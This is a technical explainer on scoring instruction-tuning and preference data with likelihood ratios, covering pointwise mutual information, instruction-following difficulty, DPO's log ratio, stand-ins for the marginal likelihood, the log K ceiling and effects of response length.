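# Conditional versus marginal likelihood ratios as weights for alignment data: when they can be trusted

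## What the ratio measures and why it is used on alignment data

A language model can compute the probability of a response both with and without the prompt. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the factor by which the prompt makes the response more likely. Alignment data are the examples developers use to train a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Curators of this data use the ratio to find prompts and responses that do not belong together, then drop those pairs or give them less weight in training.

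### Likelihood, loss and perplexity

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the".

The probability of a whole response y after a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. This is the conditional likelihood, p(y|x). The product quickly becomes tiny, so in practice people add logarithms:

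log p(y|x) = log p(y₁|x) + log p(y₂|x, y₁) + log p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Argentina?" and the response is "It's Buenos Aires". In this invented example, the response has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.99. The likelihood of the response is their product, 0.18, and the log-likelihood is −1.7. The loss is the average of the negative log-probabilities, here 0.57 per token. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 1.8, so predicting each token was on average about as uncertain as choosing among 1.8 equally likely tokens. Every extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so longer texts get lower likelihoods. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives this as the reason for preferring perplexity when comparing texts of different lengths.

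### The two kinds of alignment data

Instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce given responses to prompts. The training loss covers only the response tokens, with the prompt as context. A typical example pairs a request to translate a Spanish sentence into English with the translation. Other examples train the model to decline requests, such as when someone asks how to get another person's social security number.

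A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In one pair from Jurafsky and Martin, the prompt is "What is malaria?", the chosen response describes a disease spread by mosquitoes, and the rejected response amounts to "I don't know." Developers can use such pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual method, which uses the Bradley-Terry model. If the two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. A response whose reward is higher by 1 therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

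### The total gap and pointwise mutual information

Now take the prompt away and score "It's Buenos Aires" again. "It's" opens a fair number of texts, so give it 0.01. "Buenos" seldom comes next, say 0.0001. "Aires" follows "Buenos" whether or not anyone asked about Argentina, so it keeps its 0.99. The log-likelihood falls to −13.8, and the difference between the two scores is the total gap:

total gap = log p(y|x) − log p(y) = −1.7 − (−13.8) = 12.1 nats

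A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and a gap of 0.69 nats means that the prompt doubled the probability. Dividing the total gap by the number of tokens gives the per-token gap, here 4.0 nats. "Buenos" contributes 9.1 of the 12.1 nats and "Aires" contributes none, which is a normal degree of unevenness. *T-SHIRT* (2025), a paper on data selection, computes the change for each token and reports that it is very small for a large fraction of the response tokens in instruction data, whichever model does the scoring.

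The term p(y) hides a choice. Strictly, it is the marginal likelihood: the probability of y averaged over all prompts in a stated pool, each prompt counting as often as it occurs. The Buenos Aires sum used something else, the empty-prompt likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to y with no prompt at all. People commonly substitute the second for the first because it takes one pass of the model where the true average would take one per prompt. When both probabilities do come from one true joint distribution of prompts and responses, the total gap is the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

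PMI(x, y) = log [ p(y|x) / p(y) ] = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

In word association experiments, people see a cue word and name the first word that comes to mind, so human answers determine both probabilities. In figures from *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026), the share who answer PUSH is 0.94 after SHOVE and 0.0005 over all cues in the experiment. The ratio is 1,880, and its logarithm is 7.54 nats. The 0.0005 is the frequency of PUSH among the answers in this experiment, which may differ from its frequency in English. Because a conditional probability cannot exceed 1, the log ratio for PUSH cannot exceed −log 0.0005, or 7.60 nats, for any cue, and the value for SHOVE is close to that limit.

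A positive value means that the response is more likely after this prompt than across the pool. A value of zero means that the prompt makes no difference to the response's likelihood, as is roughly true of an "I don't know" that would fit almost any question. A negative value means that the response is less likely than usual after this prompt, as "Simmer the lentils for twenty minutes" would be after the question about Argentina.

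Averaging PMI over all prompt-response pairs, weighted by frequency, gives the mutual information between prompts and responses. For example, a pool might contain two equally common prompts. The first gets "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, and the second gets the reverse, so each answer has a marginal likelihood of 0.5. A prompt's more common answer has a PMI of log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 nats, and its less common answer has a PMI of log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 nats. The mutual information is therefore 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats.

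The mean of −log p(y) is the uncertainty about the response before anyone sees the prompt, which is 0.693 nats in this pool. The mean of −log p(y|x) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, which is 0.325 nats. For each pair, PMI is the first log term minus the second, so its mean is the uncertainty that the prompt removes. That mean is never negative, and it is zero only if prompts and responses are independent, though the PMI of a single pair can be well below zero. This assumes that the pairs come from the same distribution as the probabilities. The mean total gap that a language model assigns to someone else's dataset is not guaranteed to have these properties.

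PMI is also symmetric, meaning that the prompt is as informative about the response as the response is about the prompt. Estimates from language models lose this symmetry. In *QAQ*, a study of synthetic programming data, Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026) scored how much an answer helps to predict its question. These scores had a rank correlation of only 0.252 with scores in the usual direction, from question to answer. The researchers attribute the disagreement partly to differences in length and information density between questions and answers.

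### Where the score comes from and why curators want it

The information theorist Robert Fano defined the quantity for single pairs in 1961 and called it mutual information, a name now used for its average. In 1990 Church and Hanks applied it to words in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. Psychologists had measured association by asking people. In the most influential study, a few thousand subjects wrote down a word after each of 200 cues. Church and Hanks called this method costly and unreliable, and used counts from text instead. In 15 million words of news, "doctors" scored 11.3 bits (7.8 nats) with "dentists" and 10.7 bits with "nurses", while "doctor" scored 0.96 bits with "with". They ignored pairs that occurred together five times or fewer, because the ratio is unstable when counts are small.

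A rule like that excludes nearly every full-length response, since most occur only once. A language model avoids this problem because it assigns a probability to any text, including text that nobody has written before. Dialogue researchers then used the ratio to address dull replies. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues observed that conversation models tend to produce "I don't know" whatever the input. They blamed the practice of maximizing the likelihood of the response and proposed mutual information as the objective instead. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that "I don't know" is a probable reply to most questions, but nobody could infer the question from it.

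Curators like the ratio, much as lexicographers did, because it needs no human labels. With the empty-prompt likelihood, scoring a pair takes two passes of one model, and the model that supplies the likelihoods (the scoring model) need not be the one in training. The ratio should also expose two faults that are hard to spot by reading the response alone. The first is a response that doesn't match its prompt. In a synthetic code dataset, Lei and colleagues found the greeting "Hi!" paired with an incoherent response that began with "compensated". The second is a generic response, which is fluent and harmless but would suit many other prompts equally well. Bad pairs for comparison can be made from existing data, as in *PMIScore* (2026), a method for rating dialogue that estimates PMI with the help of responses reassigned at random to other conversations.

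### Related, good, and useful for training

Curators use the score to judge whether a response is related to its prompt (it answers this prompt rather than some other one), whether it is a good response, and whether training on it will improve a model. These are separate questions, and PMI bears directly on only the first. A few cases show how easily the answers can differ.

A false response can have a high ratio. For example, a model might answer the question "Which planet has the shortest year?" with "Venus has the shortest year, because it orbits closest to the Sun." The correct answer is Mercury, but nearly every word of the false sentence is far likelier after the question than without it, so the total log ratio will be large. A scoring model with some knowledge of astronomy might give "Mercury" a probability of 0.9 and "Venus" 0.05. If the two names are equally likely without the prompt,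 the false answer's log ratio on that token is 2.9 nats lower than the true answer's, and the rest of the sentence can easily make up for that. Language model training rewards predictable text and, as *Large Language Models* points out, has no means of enforcing truth. Human labels do not fully solve this either. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a preference pair on whether ketchup is a smoothie, in which the chosen response claims that all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies in the US. The label records only that people preferred this response to the alternative, a bare "Yes".

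Copying is a worse problem because the ratio favours it. An early GPT model, given "Translate to French: The small dog", produced "The small dog crossed the road." Half of those words come from the prompt, so they are much more probable with the prompt than without it, yet the response doesn't translate anything. A response y that repeats its prompt exactly can score close to the maximum possible for it, −log p(y). For this reason, Lei and colleagues distrust both very high and very low scores. In their reverse direction, very high scores often come from answers that echo or paraphrase the question, including made-up terms such as "gritty sulla matrix".

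The score of a correct short refusal depends on which other prompts are in the pool. Suppose a model answers "I can't help with that" to harmful requests with probability 0.3 and never says it otherwise. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, the marginal likelihood is 0.003, so the ratio is 100 and the total gap, which is the log of the ratio, is 4.6 nats. In a safety dataset where every prompt is harmful, the marginal likelihood is 0.3, so the same refusal to the same request scores zero even though it is just as good. A curator who filtered the second dataset on the total gap would remove the plainest refusals first.

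Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026) also note in *Task-Specificity Score* that, with ordinary instructions, a factual answer drawn from a passage may satisfy both "answer the question" and "summarize the passage". Such an answer scores near zero when its instruction is compared with other reasonable instructions for the same passage, however accurate the answer is. The paper warns that common filters fail to distinguish high-quality responses that suit many tasks from responses specific to one instruction.

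A pair's value for training also depends on what the model can already do. If a model gives "Mercury" a probability of 0.98 after the planet question, the answer is related and correct and has a large gap, but its loss is only 0.02, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. Curators disagree about which pairs to keep. Kadasi and colleagues keep those whose response depends most on the instruction. Others select by instruction-following difficulty (IFD), a score that rises when the model gains less from the instruction, as *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) explains. They prefer pairs where the prompt helps only a little. Both approaches use nearly the same two likelihoods, but they can rank one dataset in nearly opposite orders.

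### The other log ratio, in direct preference optimization

The alignment literature contains a second log ratio that looks almost identical on the page. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model, and it uses the quantity

β log [ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here π_θ is the model being trained, π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the same model before preference training, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the method keeps π_θ close to π_ref. Both probabilities are conditional on the same prompt but come from different models. The total gap instead compares probabilities from a single model with and without the prompt.

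Rafailov and colleagues derive their ratio from a standard goal, to maximize reward while paying a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The best model under that goal multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divides by a normalizing constant Z(x). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, and the log ratio can be used in place of the reward. The second term of the total gap, log p(y), does not cancel because it depends on the response and so has a separate value for the chosen and rejected responses.

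DPO usually begins with π_θ equal to π_ref, so its ratio starts at zero for every response to every prompt, including PUSH after SHOVE, whose PMI is 7.54 nats. During training, the DPO ratio comes to reflect what the model has learned to favour, which may be politeness or length as easily as relevance. The DPO ratio would match PMI, up to the factor β, only if the reference model gave y the probability p(y) for every prompt.

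DPO's gradient also gives more weight to a preference pair when the current model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, so those weights change at every training step. A curator who weights data by the total gap normally computes the scores once, before training starts.

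## Computing the two likelihoods

Any code that computes a training loss can compute the conditional log-likelihood of a response given its prompt. Computing the marginal log-likelihood requires choosing what to put in place of the prompt, and that choice can change a score by several nats.

### The procedure

1. Choose a scoring model that returns the probability of every token in a text supplied to it. Open-weight models do this, but hosted models often don't. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, leaves GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 out of one comparison for that reason.
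2. Lay out the prompt and response in the model's usual format. Chat models come with a chat template, which is fixed text and markers that separate the user's message from the reply. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, needs just a plain layout such as "Question:" before the prompt and "Answer:" before the response.
3. Run the model over the whole sequence and add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens. Ignore the prompt tokens, whose log-probabilities sum to log p(x) and have no place in the gap.
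4. Swap the prompt for a stand-in, run the model again, and add up the log-probabilities of the same response tokens. The total gap is the first sum minus this one.

Everything except the prompt should stay fixed between the two runs. If a long prompt pushes the end of the response past the model's input limit, the first sum covers fewer tokens than the second and the gap comes out too large. An end-of-text marker should count in both sums or in neither. The first token of the response needs particular care, because a tokenizer may split the start of the response differently when the text before it changes. Batch size and GPU type can also affect the sums. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) note in *OLMES*, a standard for testing language models, that these can flip a choice between two nearly equal answers.

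Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, computed the gap with 481 models on 10,000 pairs from each of two open instruction datasets, Tulu 3 and Infinity-Instruct. They used each model's own chat template and left the user's message blank for the second score. For each score separately, they raised the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods to a common floor. This suits their purpose of comparing models, but it is risky for a curator to copy, because two pairs that fall below both floors get the same gap, whatever their real gaps are.

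### Why the second score is harder

Written out, the marginal likelihood is

p(y) = Σₓ p(x) p(y|x)

In a dataset of 10,000 prompts, the exact value takes 10,000 runs per response, or 100 million for the whole dataset.

With no prompt, a base model gives the probability that a document begins with y. "Yes, but only on weekends" is an ordinary answer to a question about opening hours, but few documents begin that way, so its empty-prompt likelihood will be very low and the gap between its two likelihoods very large. "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants…" could open an encyclopedia article, so it would get a smaller gap even if it fits its own prompt just as well. The error from using an empty prompt therefore depends on the response's style and can change the ranking of responses.

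Oyama and colleagues distinguish two averages that people tend to confuse. PMI requires the average over the prompts in the dataset. They treat the empty-prompt likelihood as a rough substitute for the other average, which is over the prompts the model itself would produce.

Woodrow and Piech measured how much a poor estimate of the marginal affects PMI estimates. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to state the probabilities for pairs whose true PMI they knew from human answers, then replaced the model's marginal with the true frequency. The rank correlation with true PMI rose from 0.70 to 0.88 on word associations and from 0.57 to 0.65 on emotion labels for Reddit comments, but barely changed on a task with only three possible labels. The size of the gain depends on which term varies more from pair to pair. The variance of log p(y) was 3.9 times that of log p(y|x) for the word associations, 2.7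 times for the emotions and 0.07 times for the three labels. Responses in instruction data range from one word to several pages, so log p(y) also varies widely there, and errors in it are likely to matter.

### Four stand-ins for the marginal likelihood

The simplest option is to put no text before the response, except perhaps a start-of-text marker. This requires no design decisions, but the likelihood then also depends on how documents usually begin.

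The bare chat template partly solves that problem, because the markers show that a reply comes next. But a chat model still tends to answer a blank message with a greeting or an offer of help, so responses that open that way get a high second score and a small gap. Some templates also insert a default system message, in which case the gap measures what the user's message adds to it.

A domain premise is a short string, such as "Answer:", that indicates the type of task without including the particular question. It takes no more compute than a blank message and makes short, answer-like text more probable. It suits data where all the responses are of the same type, but no single premise fits a general instruction dataset that mixes poems, code and arithmetic.

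Averaging over other prompts from the dataset comes closest to the definition. This method samples K prompts for each response and computes the probability of the response after each prompt. It must then average these probabilities, not their logs. If a response has probabilities of 0.3, 0.0003 and 0.0003 after three prompts, the log of the average is −2.3, but the average of the logs is −5.8, which would inflate the gap by 3.5 nats. Code should combine the values with a log-sum-exp function, because the probability of a long response can be too small for a computer to store.

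Oyama and colleagues compared this average with the blank message on 26 models. They shuffled the Tulu 3 prompts ten times so that no response kept its own prompt, and averaged each response's ten likelihoods. Across the models, the mean gaps under the two methods had a correlation of 0.81 and a rank correlation of 0.69. They conclude that the blank message is a practical substitute when comparing models. But a curator ranks pairs under one model, and these correlations don't measure how well the two methods agree on that ranking. The models are also not very varied, since 20 of the 26 descend from Llama 3 or 3.1.

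A curator can check this on a sample. Scoring 300 responses against 50 prompts each takes 15,000 runs, which is enough to see whether the lower-compute stand-in ranks the responses in roughly the same order as these scores do.

### The log K ceiling

Suppose that the true prompt x is one of the K prompts in the average. No term in the sum is negative, so the average cannot fall below the true prompt's own share:

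p̂(y) = [ p(y|x₁) + … + p(y|x_K) ] / K ≥ p(y|x) / K

Dividing p(y|x) by p̂(y) therefore gives at most K, and so

log p(y|x) − log p̂(y) ≤ log K

The ceiling is 2.3 nats for 10 prompts, 4.6 for 100 and 6.9 for 1,000. "It's Buenos Aires" had a gap of 12.1 nats against no text. Reaching that value here would require averaging over at least 180,000 prompts.

This limit applies to the total gap, however long the response, so a 200-token response scored against 100 prompts can have a per-token gap of at most 0.023 nats. Most long responses that fit their prompts will reach the limit, because they are far less likely after an unrelated prompt. Oyama and colleagues list eight models whose mean gap on Tulu 3, measured against a blank message, was between 68 and 112 nats.

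Including the true prompt in the average harms a weighting scheme more than a filter that keeps the top-scoring pairs. Let r be p(y|x) divided by the average likelihood over the other K − 1 prompts. With the true prompt included, the ratio becomes Kr / (r + K − 1). This increases with r, so the ranking stays the same apart from ties caused by rounding, but the highest scores are compressed. For K = 100, pairs with r = 100 and r = 10,000 are 4.6 nats apart when the average leaves out the true prompt but only 0.7 nats apart when it includes it, so weights proportional to the log ratio would be almost the same for both pairs.

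The ceiling is correct when the K prompts are the entire pool, because each one makes up 1/K of it and log K is the largest value PMI can take. It is an error when the K prompts stand in for a much larger dataset, because the true prompt then gets far more weight than its real share of the data.

Leaving out the true prompt removes the ceiling, but small samples can still give inaccurate estimates, because a few prompts dominate the average and whether the sample contains them is largely luck. In the earlier refusal example, one prompt in a hundred is harmful, the model refuses harmful requests with probability 0.3, and the correct gap is 4.6 nats. Ten other prompts chosen at random will include no harmful one about 90% of the time, in which case the estimated marginal is close to zero and the gap is far too large. If one of the ten is harmful, the estimate is 0.03 and the gap is only 2.3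 nats.

### Holtzman and colleagues' test of the domain premise

The most thorough early test of a stand-in, in *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), used multiple-choice questions. The paper started from a flaw in choosing the answer with the highest probability. A language model spreads its probability over every possible wording, so the right idea may be likely even when the listed wording of it is not. For example, one question is about what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". "Bathtub" isn't among the options, but it takes probability away from "Whirlpool bath".

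PMI should correct for this, since it divides out how rare a wording is, but when the researchers tried it, their estimates of p(y) "vary wildly". They said this was because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not trained to estimate the probability of an excerpt without context, and because many of the answers are extremely rare on web pages.

They replaced p(y) with the probability of the answer after a domain premise, usually the last words of the prompt:

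score = log p(y | prompt) − log p(y | domain premise)

For the prompt "The bar closed because", the premise is "because". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM" after the full prompt. Dividing each probability by that of the same answer after "because" alone ranked "it was 3 AM", the intended answer, first. For CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, the premise was "? the answer is:". GPT-3's developers had used a similar score in 2020 with the premise "A:", but reported it for only three datasets.

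Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes on 16 test sets, without further training. Depending on the model, the new score was best or tied for best on 63% to 87% of the sets. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, on the nine sets with free-text answers and on BoolQ, where every answer is yes or no. "Premise only" ignores the question and picks the answer that is most likely after the domain premise.

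| Test set | Premise only | Raw probability | Average log-likelihood | PMI with domain premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 51.9 | 79.3 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| RACE, middle school (English exams) | 22.5 | 55.7 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| RACE, high school | 22.2 | 42.4 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
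| ARC-Easy (school science) | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 37.8 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |

PMI's largest gain was on OpenBookQA, where it scored 58.0 against 33.2 for raw probability. Its clear losses were on HellaSwag, where it scored 23.7 points below the average log-likelihood, and on ARC-Easy, where it scored 10.2 points below raw probability.

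The researchers looked through both datasets for an explanation. In HellaSwag, GPT-2 wrote the wrong endings and another model filtered them. Many of those left are on topic but strange in themselves, so choosing well depends more on whether an ending makes sense than on whether it fits the passage. In ARC-Easy, they found that many correct answers are stock phrases, such as the statement that clouds form when "ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air". They also counted BoolQ as a failure because PMI did not consistently do best there with smaller models, and they attributed this to questions too hard for any of the scores. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results and did not test them experimentally.

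The "premise only" column supports the first two. Guessing on a four-option question gives 25%. The premise alone scores well above that on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, so the answer's own likelihood helps identify the correct answer, and PMI divides that information out. On OpenBookQA the premise alone scores 10.6%, so the correct answer is usually one of the less likely phrases, and dividing by its likelihood helps. For alignment data, the HellaSwag result is more worrying. An odd or garbled response that stays on topic can keep a large gap, because the gap cancels much of the evidence that the response is odd.

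Holtzman and colleagues also tried to test their explanation for the gains. They reversed the COPA items so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each of two possible contexts, which removed the competition between wordings. In one example, changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered the log-likelihood of the answer from about −16 to −20, but in the reversed version the score stayed at about −12. The overall results are less clear, since scoring by raw probability became more accurate after the reversal for some models, but for the largest its accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%.

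A later study, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), found that listing the answer choices in the prompt, along with one worked example in the same format, moves nearly all the probability onto those choices. This weakens the case for correcting the score when the prompt lists the choices. Open-ended instructions have no such list, so competition between wordings remains a problem for instruction data.

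### What evaluation standards do now

Gu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15 newer base models, from Pythia-1B to Llama 3 70B, with "Answer:" as the premise, and found the same pattern. On OpenBookQA, PMI was the best score for all 15 models, averaging 54.1% accuracy against 33.0% for raw probability. On HellaSwag, dividing the log-likelihood by the number of characters was best for all 15, averaging 74.5% against 61.2% for PMI. On ARC-Challenge, PMI was best for ten models, but the three strongest models overall did at least as well when the log-likelihood was divided by the number of characters.

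Their standard therefore uses PMI only on ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. They say that answers in these sets tend to contain unexpected words, and that the second run isn't worth the extra compute on other tests. They also considered PMI for BoolQ, where it would correct a model's bias towards "yes" or "no", but decided that a model should be able to handle such common words without this correction. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies PMI to the same three tests on the same premise.

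The question matters less for stronger models. Gu and colleagues also list the options with letters and score only the letter, then report whichever format does better. Llama 3 70B gets 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with PMI on the full answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), after instruction tuning, evaluators mostly have the model write an answer and check it for an exact match.

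Multiple-choice results only partly apply to data curation. A multiple-choice test compares short answers to the same question, so a poor premise will often distort their scores in similar ways, and some of the error cancels. A curator has no reason to expect the errors to match, because the responses may be as different as a recipe, a proof and a refusal, each following a different prompt.

### Choosing the scoring model

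A scoring model used to find mismatched pairs only needs to predict well. If the aim is to find what a particular model has yet to learn, that model should do the scoring, as in the original use of IFD. Others use separate models for scoring and training. For example, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, computed scores with Qwen3-8B-Base and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them.

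Model size can make a large difference. Woodrow and Piech compared two Llama 3.1 models by how well their token probabilities tracked the frequencies of human answers. On word associations, the rank correlation was 0.24 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.43 for the 70-billion-parameter model. On the task with three labels, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.55. In a separate test, the smaller model scored summaries of what a programming student understands by how well they pointed to that student's code. It preferred a teacher's summary to a generic one in only 27% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Woodrow and Piech did not run the larger model on this test, so size may not explain the poor result. Small models can still be good enough for some filtering. The selection method Superfiltering, for example, relies on small and large models ranking instruction data similarly.

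The choice between a base and a chat model partly determines what can stand in for the missing prompt, since a blank user message only makes sense with a chat template. Chat models have also learned a particular style, and may assign low likelihoods to responses written in another style, both with and without the prompt. This penalty cancels in the difference between the two log-likelihoods only if it is the same in both.

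The gap also depends on the scoring model's past training data. Oyama and colleagues report that further training on Tulu 3 raised the mean gap on that dataset from 78 to 112 nats for a small chat model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. The model's conditional log-likelihood rose by 108 nats, so most of the improvement also appeared with a blank message. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mean gap rose by only 6 nats. A cutoff chosen with one scoring model therefore cannot be used with another, and a model already trained on the dataset gives unreliable scores for it.

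A good chatbot is not necessarily a good scoring model. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Gemma-4 answered 86.6% of one set of security questions correctly when the evaluators ranked the options by token probability, but only 45.7% when it wrote out its answers. Qwen3.6 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 59.2% by token probability and 85.9% with written answers. Public rankings are mostly based on written answers, so they are a weak guide to choosing a scoring model.

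### Prompt wording

Small changes in layout usually have little effect on averages. Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation after option labels, added a blank line, replaced "Answer" with "Correct answer", and swapped some of the worked examples. Across five models and three tests, the average accuracy over all versions differed from the standard version's accuracy by at most 1.4 points. However, a curator acts on individual scores, and many of these can change without much effect on an average over hundreds of questions.

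Larger changes to the prompt's wording matter more. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompt templates for deciding whether a film review is positive. With the largest GPT-3, raw probability averaged 72.5% accuracy across templates, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points. PMI, which divides by the second likelihood, averaged 74.8% with a standard deviation of 14.0 points, so the division barely reduced the dependence on wording.

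Some of the sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) ranked open models on ARC-Challenge under different prompt wordings. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.30 when fixed rules scored the output, and 0.92 when another language model judged it. Computing a likelihood gap involves no judging step that could discount harmless differences in phrasing.

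One remedy is to average over several phrasings. Lee and colleagues score each step of a mathematical solution by how much it raises the log-likelihood of the correct answer, minus how much it raises that of wrong answers. They compute this under four templates that give the same instruction in different words, then take the mean:

score = (1/4) × (score₁ + score₂ + score₃ + score₄)

Each template appears in both runs, with and without the step, so any effect common to both cancels before the averaging. This requires four times as many runs. The same method would work for prompts and responses if the paraphrases keep the meaning of the prompt. A paraphrase that drops a constraint such as "in under 50 words" is a different prompt.

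In *Pay More Attention to the Robustness of Prompt for Instruction Data Mining*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) add each pair's ordinary IFD score to its IFD scores for six deliberately altered prompts, with changes that include typos, substituted words and irrelevant additions. For example, "Give three tips for staying healthy" becomes "Give three tips for staying salubrious" or gains a string of random characters at the end. They keep the pairs with the highest sums, where even the unaltered prompt tends to help little.

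They then trained two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on subsets of two instruction datasets. The new score beat plain IFD in all 11 comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.0 points of average accuracy on four benchmarks. The paper gives no spread over repeated training runs, so the smallest differences could be noise. The experiment also doesn't show that the sum measures relatedness better. A pair can get a high sum because its response has little to do with the prompt, or because a typo is enough to disrupt the model's predictions.

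## How response length changes the score

The total gap is a sum of one term per token, so it depends partly on the response's length. Papers handle this differently, and the choice of method can affect which pairs a curator keeps.

### Four forms of the score

Let N be the number of tokens in the response, L₀ its mean loss without the prompt, and L₁ its mean loss with the prompt. Four scores are in common use:

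total gap G = N (L₀ − L₁)

per-token gap g = L₀ − L₁

loss ratio = L₁ / L₀ = 1 − g / L₀

perplexity ratio = exp(L₁) / exp(L₀) = exp(−g)

The perplexity ratio carries the same information as the per-token gap but ranks pairs in reverse order. The loss ratio also depends on L₀, which measures how predictable the response is on its own. Multiplying the loss ratio's numerator and denominator by N gives log p(y|x) / log p(y). The total gap is at most −log p(y), so one minus the loss ratio is the total gap as a fraction of its maximum.

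Papers use the name IFD for both the ratio of mean losses and the ratio of perplexities. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the score in *From Quantity to Quality* as a ratio of mean losses. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*, use a ratio of perplexities, as do *T-SHIRT* and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training data for the hardware description language Verilog, still divides one loss by the other.

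An IFD of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a ratio of perplexities or of losses. A perplexity ratio of 0.8 always corresponds to a gap of 0.22 nats per token, while a loss ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of 0.3 nats per token if L₀ is 1.5 and 0.6 if L₀ is 3.0.

Li and colleagues drop pairs with an IFD above 1, because the prompt in those pairs makes the response harder to predict and so probably doesn't belong with it. This rule removes the same pairs under either ratio, since both equal 1 exactly when the gap is zero. The choice of ratio changes only the ranking of the remaining pairs.

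Three invented responses show how much it can change:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Mean loss without the prompt | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Mean loss with the prompt | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Total gap (nats) | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Per-token gap (nats) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loss ratio | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Perplexity ratio | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Measured by total gap, B and C depend on their prompts far more than A does, but A ranks first by per-token gap. B and C have the same perplexity ratio because both have a per-token gap of 0.2 nats. Their loss ratios differ because that gap is a quarter of C's loss and only 13% of B's.

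The two ratios can also give opposite rankings. A fourth response, with a mean loss of 4.0 without the prompt and 3.4 with it, has a loss ratio of 0.85 and a perplexity ratio of 0.55. A curator who keeps high-IFD pairs would prefer this response to C when using the loss ratio, but not when using the perplexity ratio.

Length can make opposite policies produce the same selection. A curator who keeps the highest total gaps and one who keeps the highest perplexity ratios would both choose B and C over A.

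### Why the gap per token shrinks

The early words of a response reveal its topic, which makes later words easier to predict even without the prompt, much as "Buenos" made "Aires" predictable in the earlier example. The first "lentils" in a recipe is surprising without the prompt, but by the third sentence, words like "onions" and "simmer" are nearly as predictable without the prompt as with it.

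*T-SHIRT* reports results on Alpaca-GPT-4, a dataset of 52,000 instructions with responses written by GPT-4. When GPT-2 does the scoring, the instruction changes the log-probability of about 22% of response tokens by at most 0.01 nats. The share is about 28% with either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B.

There is also a mathematical reason. Because PMI is symmetric, it equals log p(x|y) − log p(x), and since log p(x|y) is at most zero,

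PMI(x, y) ≤ −log p(x)

The PMI between a prompt x and its response is at most −log p(x), however long the response is. For a 15-token prompt with an average loss of 3 nats per token, that limit is 45 nats, so the per-token gap is at most 0.9 nats for a 50-token response and 0.045 nats for a 1,000-token response. The log K ceiling is the special case in which K prompts are equally common. A gap measured against an empty prompt isn't a true PMI and can exceed the limit, but a short request can still contribute only a limited amount of information to a long answer.

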